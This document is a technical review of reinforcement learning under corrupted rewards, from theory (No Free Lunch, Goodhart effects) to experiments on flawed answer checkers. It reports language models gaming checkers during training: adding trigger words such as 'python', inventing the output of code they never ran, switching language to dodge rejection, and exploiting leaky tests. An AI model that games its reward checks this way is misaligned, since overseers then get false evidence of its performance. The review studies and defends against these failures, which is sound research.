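"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" includes a No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that if any reward function and any corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of r* becomes 1 − r* and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

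For example, suppose a robot divides 100 steps between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for every step. In one environment, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, and in another it is the reverse. The robot's observations are the same in both, so it can't learn which one it is in, however much experience it has. If it spends 70 steps in the shower, it earns 30 in the first environment and 70 in the second. The two totals add up to 100 however it divides its time, so in at least one environment it earns at most 50 when it could have earned 100.

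Designers rarely believe that every kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the task much easier by assuming that only a few states have wrong rewards, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that low true rewards are uncommon. They prove that an agent can still lose almost all the reward it could have earned, with an average regret per step as high as 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states whose rewards might be wrong.

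This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and also for a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for corruption. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every possible environment, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected true reward. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one it considers best, say the state that shows 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, these two errors make the agent lose 0.9 at every step. With 1,000 states, two errors can make it lose 0.999 per step.

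These are worst cases. The Bayesian agent does as well as any agent can on average across the environments it considers possible, weighted by its own probabilities. It does badly when those probabilities are misleading, and it can't find out that they are, because it observes a state's reward only while in that state. Nothing it observes in other states can contradict an inflated reward. As remedies, Everitt and colleagues propose giving the agent feedback about a state from outside that state, and having it choose randomly among high-reward states.

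### What the random-noise model assumes

Wang and colleagues reply that their results do not contradict the theorem because they "consider a stochastic noise generation model". But randomness alone is not enough, because confusion matrices also have mirror images. As with the method that uses three observations per state-action pair, the observations alone don't determine whether J is 0.7 or −0.7, and the best policy in one case is the worst in the other.

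The method avoids the theorem's conclusion by making two further assumptions. The designers must know the matrix, or at least know that J is positive, and the same matrix must apply in every state. Wang and colleagues start from a general function of state and reward, as Everitt and colleagues do, but then restrict it to error rates that do not depend on the state. Chen and colleagues also assume that the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward.

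The problem is solvable because the same matrix applies everywhere. The robot can measure its sensor's error rates in the kitchen and apply them in the bathroom. But if the sensor fails only in the shower, error rates measured in the kitchen are useless for the shower.

Wang and colleagues argue that their model can cover an adversary, such as one that reverses the reward values. This is true if the adversary reverses rewards at the same rate in every state. An adversary that chose which states to tamper with would violate the model's assumption.

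### How correction fails when errors recur

A surrogate reward depends only on the observed value. If the robot observes 1 for cleaning the floor and 1 for standing in the shower, the correction changes both to 1.286 at the error rates of the running example. With two reward levels and a positive J, the correction keeps the order of the actions, so a broken action that looks best before the correction still looks best afterward. With more levels, the correction can change the order, but it still treats two actions alike if their observed rewards have the same distribution.

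Repeated visits don't reveal the error either. Twenty visits to the shower produce twenty rewards of 1, so majority voting, Romoff and colleagues' predictor, and Chen and colleagues' critic all converge to 1.

A broken action can even make the sensor look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example with five state-action pairs, the vote gave 11 errors among 55 observations of true 1s, so the estimate of ρ⁻ was correct at 0.2. Suppose the agent also tries a broken pair 100 times, and its observed reward is always 1. The vote counts these as 100 correct observations of a true 1, and the estimate of ρ⁻ falls to 11/155, or about 0.07. The more often the agent uses the broken pair, the lower the estimate gets.

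When errors depend on the action, the error rates change whenever the agent changes its behaviour, so a correct measurement of them soon goes out of date.

### A thousand actions, ten of them broken

These problems can combine, as when an agent chooses among 1,000 actions with rewards of 0 or 1. For ten of the actions, the observed reward is always 1 but the true reward is always 0. For the other 990, the observed reward is always correct. These 990 actions yield a reward of 1 half the time on average, and the best of them does so 90% of the time.

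At first the agent tries all the actions equally often. In 1,000 tries, it gets about 495 true 1s and 505 true 0s, and ten of the 0s appear as 1. The error rates are therefore

ρ⁺ = 10/505 = 0.0198, ρ⁻ = 0 and J = 0.980

The correction leaves an observed 1 at 1 and turns an observed 0 into −0.0198/0.980 = −0.020. The corrected reward then averages 1.0 for a broken action and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.898 for the best honest action. An agent that maximises the corrected reward therefore chooses a broken action, even though this reward signal is excellent by the usual standard.

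Keeping the error rates up to date may not be enough. Suppose the designers know the exact rates at every moment, while the agent divides its choices between the broken actions and the best honest one.

| Share of broken choices | ρ⁺ | J | Surrogate for an observed 0 | Average surrogate, best honest action | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.092 | 0.908 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
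| 10% | 0.526 | 0.474 | −1.11 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.091 | −10 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.011 | −90 | −8.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | none | none | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A broken action always earns a surrogate reward of 1. The honest action earns less and less, so the updated correction pushes the agent towards the broken actions more strongly than the original did. In the last row, J is 0 and the matrix has no inverse.

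The surrogates still give an unbiased measure of the agent's overall performance. With 50% broken choices, they average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.45, which is exactly the average true reward. But the correction makes up for the false positives by lowering the value of every observed 0. Only honest actions ever show a 0, so the deduction falls on the wrong actions.

The example is simple because the agent can pick any action directly. A language model has to sample answers to find the ones a verifier wrongly accepts, then learn what they have in common. Even so, Egashira and colleagues have seen a verifier's false-positive rate rise to nearly 1 during training.

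### Lucky errors shrink with more data

An agent can also pick a bad action because random errors happened to favour it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high. With 30 such options, it would be about 2 too high.

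The disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart. This was still the case after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some of the paper's simulated figures. More data also reduces the disappointment. If each estimate is the average of 100 observations, its standard deviation is 0.1, and the expected disappointment with three options falls to 0.085.

In the example with a thousand actions, suppose that every honest action except the best one succeeds exactly half the time. About one of these 989 actions will succeed in all of its first ten tries and look as good as a broken action, but the chance that it also succeeds in all of the next ten is only 1 in 1,024. A broken action has a recurring error, so its observed reward is 1 on every try.

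Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which typically pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. For recurring errors, this works only if the analyst knows something about where the errors occur. An analyst who knew that no honest action succeeds more than 90% of the time would distrust an action with 100 successes in 100 tries. But if some honest actions always succeed, the analyst can't tell from a perfect record alone whether an action is honest.

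Q-learning is prone to the same curse because each update uses the highest estimated value in the next state. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz. If the estimates for m actions have random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, an update target can be too high by up to

γ · ε · (m − 1)/(m + 1)

on average. With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 0.81. The excess then spreads to the values of earlier states. It does no harm if it is equal everywhere, but usually it isn't.

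Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of value estimates that learn from different experiences. One set picks the best action and the other supplies its value, so if the first overestimates an action by chance, the second usually doesn't. On Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues' version produced more accurate values than DQN and much higher scores on several games. Double Q-learning would not help with the broken actions, because both sets would learn a reward of 1 for them.

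However, more data does not remove every overestimate in Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced overestimates without noise by fitting curves to exact values at a few states. The curves were wrong between those states, and taking the maximum over ten curves favoured the ones that were too high.

### Fixed errors that have nothing to do with quality

Some reward errors are fixed for a given output but unrelated to its quality. For example, a learned reward model might consistently overrate one answer and underrate another. Scoring an answer again gives the same result, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error, but the highest-scoring answers may still be better than average.

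*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case for reward models trained on human feedback. It writes the observed score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. If V and X are independent, the result of selecting high scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If V and X both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance, the true value is on average half the score. Outputs that score 6 have an average true value of 3, and outputs that score 10 have an average true value of 5. Stricter selection therefore keeps improving the average true value, although the scores exaggerate it.

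The result is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A very high score then almost always comes from an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, raising the score threshold eventually returns the average true value of the outputs above it to the average of all outputs, so in the limit selection achieves nothing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

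A KL penalty does not prevent a policy from exploiting reward errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model's outputs have an error above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t increases its average score by about 10 or more. For t = 1,000, the share of these outputs rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, a share of 0.001% is enough, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The policy gets the same gain in score with almost no penalty, while its true value hardly changes. If errors above t instead had probability e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

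Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with especially high scores and found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

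Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of the true value, but Kwa and colleagues think they are not independent in practice. In an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), true quality fell after too much optimisation against a reward model. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

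Unbiased errors can also cause trouble if their size depends on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is normal with variance 1, and X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, since only these can have large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An output with V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold than one with V = 0, and this advantage grows with the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because the average true value levels off at 1, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it could increase without limit.

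An upper limit on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, which requires extremely large errors. The limit doesn't protect against broken actions, whose observed reward in the example never exceeds 1. When rewards are either 0 or 1, errors can't be independent of the true reward, because they can only raise a true 0 or lower a true 1.

Fixed errors also limit what an agent can learn from a two-valued verifier, even when they follow no pattern. In the earlier example with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the verifier accepted 24 of 30 right answers and 7 of 70 wrong ones. Suppose these verdicts never change, and the agent learns to give only accepted answers, in the same proportions as before. It is then right in 24 of 31 cases, or 77%, and has no incentive to change because every answer already earns the higher reward. If the errors were drawn anew at each check, the 7 wrong answers would fail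 nine out of ten later checks on average, and the agent would learn to avoid them.

### A separate matrix for each state

Giving each state its own matrix would not let the random-noise model correct the reward in the shower. Wang and colleagues' theorems allow separate matrices, but only if every one has an inverse. The shower's matrix has no inverse because both of its rows are (0, 1), since the sensor shows 1 whatever the true reward is. Designers who knew this matrix would still have to ignore the reward in the shower and get the true one in some other way.

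If the sensor is merely unreliable in a state, its matrix is invertible but still has to be estimated. Research on label noise faces the same problem when each example has its own matrix. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that noisy labels alone do not identify such matrices. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists the assumptions existing methods make to get around this: a limit on the error rates, noise that depends on parts of the example, or additional information about the matrix.

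Several independent labels for the same example would also work. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three informative labels are enough and two are not, which matches the three observations per state-action pair used in the earlier method. However, the labels must be independent given the true class, so three verdicts from the same deterministic checker amount to one label. Designers would need three checkers that make different mistakes, because their agreement is misleading if all three accept an answer for the same bad reason.

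Cheng and colleagues assume that similar examples have similar matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking things in similar ways. For rewards, designers could likewise group states or answers and estimate one matrix per group. This can work if they know what causes the errors and the errors within each group are close to random. For example, they could estimate separate error rates for fractions and whole numbers.

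Grouping fails if the groups mix broken and honest actions. Suppose all ten broken actions fall into a group with 90 honest ones that succeed half the time. If the agent tries them all equally often, ten of every 55 true 0s appear as 1, so the group has ρ⁺ = 0.18 and J = 0.82. The correction then changes an observed 0 to −0.22, which lowers the honest actions' average from 0.5 to 0.39, while the broken ones still average 1. To separate the broken actions from the honest ones, the designers would have to group actions by what breaks the reward, which they often don't know.

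The designers can look for broken actions by checking some of the true rewards, but their chance of finding one depends on which actions they check. A hundred checks of actions chosen at random would miss all ten broken ones more than a third of the time. Once the agent uses broken actions for half of its choices, five checks of the actions it takes have a 97% chance of finding at least one. Exploiting an error therefore makes it easier to find, as long as someone keeps checking after training has started. But finding one broken action doesn't help find the other nine unless the designers can see what they have in common.

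Checks can also correct the reward directly, without any matrix. Suppose the designers check a random 5% of the agent's actions. Unchecked actions keep their observed reward, and a checked action receives

r̃ + (r* − r̃)/0.05

In 19 cases out of 20, a broken action then earns a reward of 1. In the other case it earns 1 − 20 = −19, so it averages 0, its true reward. Honest actions keep their rewards, because r* and r̃ are equal for them. The method works whichever actions have reward errors, even when the agent's behaviour changes, provided that the checks are correct and the agent can't predict them.

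The drawback is again variance. The reward for a broken action has a standard deviation of 4.4, and the agent may learn to favor the action before anyone checks it. After ten tries of a broken action, there is a 60% chance that nobody has checked any of them and the agent has received a reward of 1 every time.

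## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger the errors

The agent with a thousand actions could choose a broken action directly, but a language model has to write answers, come across some whose rewards are too high, and learn to repeat what those answers have in common. Egashira and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a task where a program can compute every true reward.

### An arithmetic checker with planted errors

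The task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers per question. An exact checker recorded the true rewards, but the models learned from a checker with a planted error:

- **Random flips.** The checker rejected right answers, or accepted wrong ones, with a probability of 20% or 50%.
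- **Format and language.** It rejected right answers that contained the LaTeX mark for a displayed formula or, in another run, those that lacked it. In the most extreme version, it rejected every right answer written in English.
- **Near misses.** It accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the true value. The sum above is 79.637, so a tolerance of 10% allows anything from 71.7 to 87.6.
- **Keywords.** It accepted any answer that contained a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

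Real checkers make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin's audit of mathematics checkers, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), found one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 new questions after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
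| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, ρ⁺ = 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, ρ⁻ = 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the formula mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Random flips and false negatives caused a delay, in which the true reward rose more slowly but ended near the clean result. Near misses and "Certainly" caused a plateau, in which the true reward stopped rising too early. With "python", the true reward collapsed to almost zero.

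OLMo's run with random false negatives ended 13.5 points below the clean one, so "delay" understates the harm. False negatives also hurt OLMo more than equally frequent false positives, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found on hard programming problems. This fits the earlier calculation that false negatives slow GRPO more once a model answers most questions correctly. For Qwen, false positives did more harm, but only by two points.

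In the near-miss runs, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned a reward of 1, so learning stopped. The models in the plateau runs also learned less arithmetic than their scores suggest, because making the untrained Qwen's sampling less random alone raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. With 16 attempts per question, though, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" still solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% for the clean model.

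The overall pattern was the same across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one keyword did more damage than another

Both models changed their answers in ways that went beyond adding the keyword. With "Certainly", the models began by writing "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote code that was never run and then made up its output. In one example, the made-up output was about −33.05, but the correct answer was 79.637.

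Shao and colleagues had found that writing code without running it went along with better answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Here the same habit went along with worse ones, so the effect of rewarding it depends on the model and the task. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over all answers y in S_t

S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is an answer's group-relative advantage under the true reward. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, C is −0.33.

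To find three-word phrases that could serve as triggers, the researchers then sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained one model for each of 51 phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. The four examples below show the main outcomes.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
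|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether common or rare at the start. They occur in good answers, so they spread as the model improves, until the checker accepts everything. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

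A phrase that always earns a reward of 1 can still disappear, because its benefit depends on what other answers earn. If 20% of answers without the phrase are correct, using it raises the average reward by 0.8. If 90% are correct, using it adds only 0.1. A model that rarely writes the phrase may therefore learn arithmetic before it learns to use the phrase.

The four examples do not fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product is 0.033 for "to the result" and −0.017 for "reason step by", and both did worse than "let me verify", whose product of −0.008 lies between them. Conditional advantage and initial frequency therefore have to be considered separately.

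Both can be measured before training, but only if the trigger is known and a trusted checker can grade the sample. The experiment covers a narrow range of trigger frequencies. "Rare" here means about one answer in twenty, and much rarer triggers may behave differently. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it.

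Some triggers are hard for the policy to learn to produce. When the checker accepted every answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. Wider ranges, and ranges around the model's usual length, were easier to exploit.

When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. A less reliable trigger probably has less effect because a model can earn more by answering correctly without it. A trigger that always works earns the maximum reward, but at 80%, code with invented output earns 0.8 on average, while a model that gets 86% of sums right without the trigger earns 0.86.

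### A lower error rate with a worse result

The near-miss checker accepted errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues also tested a version that accepted near misses only when they were too high, and another that accepted them only when they were too low. Each correctly rejected answers in half of the original error region, so the false-positive rate was lower at the start and J was higher.

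Both versions nevertheless gave worse results than the original, especially with OLMo. The false-positive rate again rose to almost 1. The researchers suggest that a one-sided region systematically pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. With a two-sided region, overestimates and underestimates earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model in either direction.

Anyone choosing between these checkers by their initial error rates would therefore choose the wrong one. Measuring the rates more precisely would not help, because the checkers differ in which wrong answers they accept.

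### False negatives that the models learned to avoid

The checker that rejected English answers began with a false-negative rate close to 1. Such a checker provides almost no information under the random-noise model. Yet both models eventually learned the task, because the checker accepted and rewarded a few of their early correct answers.

Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that confused the language-detection software. Both strategies lowered the false-negative rate, and the models could then learn arithmetic. The designers might still object, since they presumably wanted answers in readable English. If r* includes that requirement, the models in these runs also ended up exploiting an error.

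A false negative does lasting damage when the model cannot avoid it. If a checker rejects every answer to geometry questions, for example, the model learns nothing from those questions.

Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English answers with the undeserved reward for "Certainly", and let the rejection take priority when both applied. Qwen again switched to Chinese, so it stopped writing "Certainly" and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

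### Wrong labels from a model's own mistakes

A checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that makes the same mistake as the reference. Zhu and Kang studied this case using labels from Shao and colleagues' experiments. These supposedly wrong labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes.

They first checked 20 labels and found that eight were actually correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the correct answers to each question, and used another program and GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions. They checked 100 of the remaining labels by hand and found none that were correct.

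After training on this cleaned set of wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The gap on MATH-500 was only 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments, probably because correct labels hidden in their data made wrong labels look less harmful. The average drop across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%.

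The model learned little beyond format from the wrong labels. Rewarding it just for putting the answer in a box worked at least as well. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt, but did worse when both had several.

Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop. The wrong labels are answers the model already tends to give, so they are easy to match. During training, the average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels, and the model explored less. Gupta and Joshi, though, list these labels among the errors a model cannot exploit. Both descriptions are partly right, because the model does collect undeserved rewards, but a mistake that matches one label rarely helps with another question. There is no equivalent of "python" that works everywhere, which may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

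### Why the forward correction failed

Zhu and Kang also trained models with 50% wrong labels and gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true noise rates. The correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other algorithms designed to make training more stable or less biased. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

A simplified example shows why knowing the rates was not enough. Suppose half of the labels are wrong and one wrong answer in ten matches the wrong label. If right and wrong answers are equally common for both groups of questions, the error rates are:

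| Questions | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong label | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Half of the questions have a perfect signal and the other half a slightly reversed one, although the overall J of 0.45 looks like that of a weak but useful signal. With ρ⁻ = 0.5, the forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. On a wrongly labelled question, every right answer therefore gets −0.5 and every wrong answer that matches the label gets 0.5. Separate rates for each question would solve the problem in theory, but the designers would need to know which labels are wrong, and they could then correct or remove those labels.

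The forward correction has done better against another systematic error, a checker that rejected correct answers in certain formats. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised Cai and colleagues' score from 20.4 to 31.2. Each update only has to point in roughly the right direction because a model can learn to avoid the rejected formats, whereas it can avoid a wrong label only by giving the wrong answer.

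### Leaky tests whose errors did not spread

Not every recurring false positive becomes more common during training. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two sets of unit tests for the same 250 Python exercises. The original set had about three tests per exercise and let some wrong programs pass, while the stricter set had about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with each set, using five random seeds.

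The original tests gave a training reward 8.37 points higher than the stricter ones. Both groups of models improved, and on new problems they differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Of the programs that the original tests accepted, 14.5% failed the stricter tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear increase.

These figures overstate the number of wrong programs, because the stricter tests reject some correct ones. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed only the original tests and classified 47.6% as wrong.

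The result fits the idea that a model needs a trigger it can reuse. A gap in one exercise's tests rewards a particular mistake there, while "python" worked on every sum. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught them new ways to cheat. Even in the exercise exploited most often, the 55 wrong programs were all different.

GRPO also gave the policy little incentive to prefer wrong programs, because an accepted wrong program gets the same advantage as an accepted right one in its group. Wrong programs are the only ones with a positive advantage when no right program is accepted, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

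Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models and then trained them for 800 steps. The share of false positives still did not grow, although the test with Llama-3.2-1B could easily have missed a slow increase. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Larger models might find strategies that work across exercises, especially if they can change the tests themselves.

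### The wider pattern and shifting error rates

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors usually only slow learning. Errors tied to particular questions, like those of Zhang's tests, have limited effects or gradually reduce accuracy. Training plateaus or collapses when the model can learn to trigger false positives.

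Models have also found triggers that nobody planted. In work by Zhao and colleagues, a judge accepted phrases that typically introduce an explanation, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

Error rates can also change when the policy hasn't learned to trigger errors, because a better model makes more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without reference answers. It correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so ρ⁺ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A correction calibrated on the weaker models would be badly wrong for the stronger ones. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6%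 on easy ones.

That study compared different models instead of following one through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the shift as a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers. The evidence is more direct when a model generates its own rewards. In one run that used the model's most common answer as the label, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising.

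The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from a single seed or a single combination of model and judge.

### Errors that depend on a robot's behaviour

Robot controllers can learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A person watches two short clips and chooses the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. People are more likely to choose wrongly when the clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests how such errors affect RIME, a method built to find random errors in the choices.

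RIME compares each choice with the reward model's prediction, treats a large mismatch as a probable error, and may reverse the choice. This works for isolated mistakes, but the reward model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, and its predictions then match them. A wrong choice also doesn't produce a large mismatch when the model predicts that the two clips are about equally likely to be preferred.

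The researchers used a program that made perfect choices and then reversed 10% to 40% of them. The table gives average returns (higher is better) over five runs with 30% of choices reversed.

| Reversed choices | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips are similar | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Motor forces differ greatly | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Reward model is undecided | 498 | 182 | 195 |
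| Clips are similar and reward model is undecided | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All four patterns did more harm than random errors on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but none did on Walker. Across the eight kinds of patterned error and three robots, the average return was lower than with random errors in 83% of cases at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The five runs in a setting often differed by more than the averages did, so many of the individual comparisons are uncertain.

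Patterned errors can also do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared images from a pole-balancing task, 45.8% of its choices were wrong. The agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes were between images with nearly equal pole angles, where a wrong choice hardly distorts the reward. A larger model made only 7% errors, but these did more harm than random errors, although that result comes from a single run.

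Li and colleagues also report that RIME often lost to at least one of three methods that make no explicit attempt to remove errors. It missed first place in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure counts clearly against RIME.

When errors occurred in similar clips, giving less weight to the comparisons most likely to be wrong improved RIME's results on Walker. The researchers had to know which kind of error to expect. If they also knew the error rate, they could discard the right share of comparisons. If they didn't, they kept only the half least likely to be wrong, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40% but discarded many correct comparisons.

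### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

A trusted verifier may be too expensive to use on every answer, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one at regular intervals. In the runs that had plateaued, using an exact checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to get training past the plateau, though with a delay. With "python", training still collapsed, but a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the exact checker at every second step.

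Designers therefore need trusted verdicts for 10% or 50% of all answers, and they don't know beforehand which share will be enough. The models also usually kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted everything and its false-positive rate still reached 1. From then on, the models learned only from the trusted steps, so leaving out the other steps might save computation.

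### Repairing the checker or the data

The first step in repairing a checker is to find its errors, which *Where the Verifier Fails* does by rewriting reference answers. The checker has certainly made an error if it rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning (a false negative) or accepts one that changes it (a false positive), so no human or stronger model has to judge the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent forms. The method can find only errors that its rewriting rules produce, so it would miss a bias toward the word "python" unless someone thought to test for it.

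For code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* offers an audit that also takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. These counts predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test sets would remove about half of the false positives. However, the audit requires a stricter set of tests, and here the repair made the training reward more accurate without making the models much better.

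Repairing a judge can prevent collapse. *AdvJudge-Zero* trained the judge to reject the inputs that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed on two data sets collapsed again. But a new search found other inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A model that trains for longer or explores more widely might find them too.

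Stronger verifiers also require more computation. Gupta and Joshi report that using a language model to recheck answers rejected by rules added 2.3 points of accuracy in one study and made training take 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues' smaller rechecking model added only 6% to the time per step, but nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers.

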